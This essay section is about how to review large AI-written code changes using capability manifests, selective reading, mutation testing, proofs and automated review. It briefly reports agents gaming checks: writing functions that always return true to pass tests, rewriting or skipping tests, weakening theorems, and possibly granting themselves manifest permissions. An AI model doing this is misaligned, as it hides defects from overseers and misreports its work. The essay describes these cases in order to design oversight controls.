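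*Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven models on security-sensitive tasks. On average, the code was vulnerable in 87% of tasks involving integer arithmetic, 56% of those involving outside input and 44% of those involving authentication. Arithmetic and password checks can both be pure code.

### Which defects a manifest helps with

A manifest can limit the damage a defect does, or it can reveal the defect by listing a capability that the task doesn't need.

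| Defect | Limits the damage? | Reveals the defect? |
|---|---|---|
| A file name that leads outside the intended folder | Yes, to the folders the program may use | No |
| Starting another program unnecessarily | Yes, if the runtime refuses | Yes, if the capability is new |
| Database commands hidden in a user's input | Only if database access is narrow, such as read-only access to one table | No |
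| Memory corruption after an integer overflow in C | Yes, if the program runs in WebAssembly | No |
| A text search that can run almost forever | No, without a separate time limit | No |
| Wrong arithmetic, undefined names, missing cases | No | No |
| Weak password scrambling or a wrong login rule | No | No |
| Ignored errors and duplicated code | No | No |

By a rough estimate, a manifest could limit or reveal between a fifth and a third of the problems counted in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, excluding code smells. The study found 51,618 such problems, and the rules that correspond to the first three rows of the table account for 9,875 of them, or 19%. The study lists only the most common rules, so the rules behind another 7,351 problems are unknown. If a manifest helped with all of those, the share would rise to 33%. The estimate counts a trivial bug the same as a dangerous one. It also leaves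 out most logic errors, and including them would lower the share.

### The case for skipping most lines

People who want to read less code can accept all this and still argue that reading every line is a poor use of time. Reviewers miss serious flaws even in short changes. A reviewer who reads only the 530 most dangerous lines out of 2,400 in the same total time can give each one about four and a half times as much attention. The rest of the code can't open a file or contact a server, whatever mistakes it contains.

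Programmers also rely on code they haven't read. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, compares coding agents to another team that provides an image-resizing service. Willison wouldn't read that team's code unless something went wrong, and has started to treat agents' code the same way, but is somewhat uneasy about this because an agent can't build a reputation as a team of people can.

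McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, goes furthest in rejecting human code review. McCarthy is the technology chief of StrongDM, a security software company whose AI team has a rule that "code must not be reviewed by humans". The team judges the software by running it through realistic tasks. Kindel (2026), in *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*, reports reading code "almost never, on exception", for example when an automated check fails strangely or something looks expensive or insecure.

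Stannard argues more narrowly that ShellSyntaxTree can go unread because it has a small, well-defined job, it can be checked against thousands of examples in under a minute, and failures in Netclaw quickly show what the examples missed. Stannard thinks that most AI-written software lacks these properties and that people should still read it.

None of these people relies mainly on a capability manifest. A manifest would strengthen their case, because test runs cover only the situations somebody thought to try, while an enforced limit applies in every situation.

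### The case against

One objection is that restricting capabilities doesn't limit the harm from a wrong answer, such as the one the faulty login rule gives.

The other objections concern the people who maintain the software. Reece (2026), in *Read the code*, argues that it would be hard to design and improve an app without keeping its basic structure in mind. Reece was replying to the developer Steve Troughton-Smith, who had compared AI agents to compilers, whose output programmers rarely read. Reece answered that compilers are deterministic. Randall, in *Someone still has to sign it*, adds that millions of people test a compiler by using it, whereas nobody outside a company will ever run a change written for it. Reading everything is hard to keep up, though. Five months after *Read the code*, Reece (2026) reported skimming more and no longer reading unit tests.

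Randall worries most about a codebase that slowly loses its structure. An agent writes a helper function that duplicates one three folders away, or lets a file grow until it should be split. Each change is defensible, but after thousands of them nobody understands the whole. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* gives some support for this, finding that about 23% of the problems it tracked were still in the latest version of the code.

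Teams also learn their own systems by reading each other's changes. Osmani asks how an engineer on call will debug a program if even the person who submitted the code can't explain it. Randall connects this to research on industrial automation, which found that operators lose their skills when machines do most of the work, and so are least able to step in when the machine fails.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's rule upends how we assign responsibility for software, and that regulators aren't ready for it. Randall points out that some AI companies will defend customers against copyright claims over generated code, but none will pay for damage from bugs.

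These are serious objections to reading no code, but weaker ones to reading selectively. A reader learns more about a program's structure from the code that connects its parts and grants them capabilities than from hundreds of lines that format dates. Pure code is also the easiest kind to debug, since the same input always produces the same failure. Randall proposes regular reviews of the whole codebase to remedy lost structure, because nobody can see the problem in a single change.

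### A review of 2,400 lines

Suppose the AI tool submits the staff portal as one change of 2,400 lines, not counting tests. The numbers are invented, but they show how a reviewer could divide the work:

| Part of the change | Lines | Share | Failures that reading it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring, which creates the capabilities and hands them to modules | 40 | 1.7% | A module with powers it doesn't need |
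| Modules with effects, which read invoices, save summaries and query the staff database | 310 | 12.9% | The overwritten summary |
| Pure code whose results others rely on | 180 | 7.5% | The wrong total, the customer name that becomes a command, the login rule |
| Other pure code, which arranges pages, draws charts and formats dates | 1,870 | 77.9% | Mostly visible mistakes, such as a mislabelled chart |

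A reviewer who reads only the wiring reads 1.7% of the change. That is enough to see that the chart code can't use the network, but it exposes none of the four failures described earlier. Reading the first three parts, which total 530 lines or 22% of the change, gives the reviewer a chance to find all four.

A compiler that tracks capabilities can pick out the wiring and the modules with effects, but it can't tell which pure code is important. Tracing which results reach a file or a screen doesn't help, because every useful pure function contributes to some output. The reviewer has to judge whether a wrong result could do serious harm before anyone noticed. A good start is Osmani's rule that a person should review any code that touches logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input. Ball, in *Do you have to know every line of code your agent writes?*, also always checks where and how a program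 stores its data.

Code that lays out web pages is easy to misclassify as safe to leave unread. If it copies a customer's name into a page unchanged, the name could contain a script that the visitor's browser will run. The reviewer can leave this code unread only if it uses a library that makes such text harmless. Otherwise, the reviewer has to read every place where the code inserts a name.

The 22% also depends on how the tool organised the program. If it had scattered file access through the page and chart code, the second group might have been 1,500 lines. As with Joe-E, a company can prevent this by having a person write the wiring and the signatures first. In a real audit of the `hyper` library with Cargo Scan, reviewers had to read an average of 13% of each package.

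Reviewers read 22% of the lines, so if defects are spread evenly, 78% of them are in code that nobody reads. The company is betting that those defects are tolerable, and it needs other ways to find them.

### Checking the lines that nobody reads

Tests suit pure code well, because its result depends only on its inputs. But if the AI tool writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both. McCarthy's team found that agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returned `true` to pass a narrow test. The team now often keeps its test scenarios outside the codebase, since agents could rewrite tests stored alongside the code.

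Randall recommends mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately adds errors to the code and checks whether the tests fail. If someone changes the division in the invoice program to multiplication and every test still passes, the tests aren't checking the total. Mutation testing is slow, so Randall would use it mainly on riskier changes from agents. A person should also look at what the tests cover. Kindel reads test plans with far more suspicion than code. If nobody is reading the code, that makes more sense than Reece's decision to skip unit tests. GitHub advises reviewers to watch for tests that an AI tool has deleted or skipped instead of fixing the code.

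A specification can be much shorter than the code it describes. For the login rule, the company could require that for every account $a$, typed password hash $t$ and day $d$,

$$\text{mayLogIn}(a, t, d) \Rightarrow t = a.\text{stored}.$$

The property to prove is that nobody gets in without the right password. A tool that tries to prove this will fail, because the function lets an administrator in with a wrong password. The reviewer can judge this one-line property more easily than the function.

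Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, applied this approach to a whole compiler. Claude Code wrote the compiler and its machine-checked correctness proofs, 38,188 lines in total, in 34 days. Rinard didn't read the verified code. The proofs left about 1,930 lines (5%) uncovered, including a 200-line specification of the programming language, a 500-line model of the processor, and the code that reads and writes text files.

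Those parts can still make a proof misleading. The compiler once stored values in a part of the processor that Apple's operating system reserves for itself. The model described the hardware but not the operating system, so a proof could easily have missed the error. An ordinary test caught it. Proofs also take a lot of work. Theorems and their proofs made up about four-fifths of the project, and finding them took most of the agent's time. A company might reasonably ask for proofs of the login rule and the totals, but not of the charts.

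Automated review is cheaper and can cover everything. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller et al., 2026) tested ten AI models on 20 software projects, comparing the bugs they found with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best run found 20.8% of those fixed bugs and cost $1,185, or about a dollar per thousand lines. Most of the models' other findings were also real bugs, but the maintainers had not fixed them.

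The models were relatively good at finding local faults. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of their findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing cases, such as a kind of input the program should support but doesn't, made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. An AI reviewer might notice that the invoice program multiplies where it should divide, but overlook that it ignores credit notes. Running the same model again may not help much, because one model's runs agreed with each other far more than with the maintainers. Newer models may find more, and reviewing one change differs from searching a whole project, but these results are still a reason to combine AI review with tests from another source.

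The company can also make mistakes easier to undo. Randall suggests releasing changes to a few users first and practising how to reverse them. This works for a badly drawn chart, but it doesn't help once the program has emailed a wrong invoice to a customer or shown salaries to a stranger.

### Who writes and approves the manifest

As with a WASI world, someone who understands the task should decide what the program may do, preferably before the AI tool writes the code. The tool can draft the permissions, since it may identify the servers a library contacts more accurately than the bookkeeper would, but a person should approve them.

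The agent must not be able to approve its own changes to the manifest. The manifest exists to limit the harm from an agent's mistakes, or from instructions planted by an attacker. If the agent can loosen that limit, the company is relying on the same judgement it wanted to check. An agent can loosen the limit even when no attacker is involved. When Rinard's agent struggled with a difficult proof, it sometimes weakened the theorem or added assumptions to make the proof easier. An agent facing a permission error could similarly add the missing permission to the manifest.

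Companies have long applied this principle to people. Randall explains that SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards for auditing companies' security, include separation of duties, so that nobody approves their own work. Regardless of who typed the code, auditors look for a named person other than its author who approved it. GitHub's coding agent can't approve or merge its own pull requests, and the developer who gave it the task can't approve them either.

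Other agents may have fewer limits. As of August 2026, according to Randall, a company couldn't let an agent upload code to a GitHub repository without the same permission also covering merges. Only the repository's own rules prevented the agent from merging its work. A company that relies on manifests should therefore set up at least these rules:

- Only named people can approve changes to the manifest, to the settings that enforce it, and to the commands that start the program.
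- The automated check uses the approved manifest from the main version of the code and ignores the agent's edited copy.
- The agent's account can't change either rule.

Once these are in place, the company can merge some changes without human review. Many projects already do this for routine library updates. Somebody decides once, in a settings file, that an update can be merged if it passes the tests. The company could make the same decision for changes that touch only the less important pure code and don't change the manifest. A named person would still be responsible for the decision and could withdraw it if too many defects got through.

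### When a new capability calls for a full reading

If a change adds `connect files.example` to the module that fetches exchange rates, the reviewer should read that whole module. Looking only at the new lines isn't enough, because the old ones can use the new connection as well. A few changes call for more:

- **The program can now get around its manifest.** This includes starting other programs, loading native code, and writing to files that the system later runs. The reviewer should read all the code that can reach the new capability, or refuse it.
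- **Private data now has a way out.** If a module that reads invoices gains a network connection, the reviewer should read everything between the two, including any code that passes data along.
- **Pure code gains its first effect.** Nobody may ever have read it, because until now it could only return a value.

Suppose the portal's chart module has 400 lines, and the AI tool changes three of them so that the module can download a font. The capability diff is one line, but 400 unread lines that handle the company's sales figures can now contact a server. The reviewer could read all 400, but it would usually be better to ask the tool to download the font in a separate module and pass it to the chart code, which would then stay pure.

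Code can also become dangerous without gaining a new capability. Suppose the AI tool reuses a date-formatting function from the unread code to decide whether an account has expired. The manifest stays the same, but a bug in that function that once put the wrong date on a chart can now let a former employee log in. The company could list the functions that its login and payment code may call, and make the build fail when that code calls anything else. A person would then read the date function before adding it to the list.
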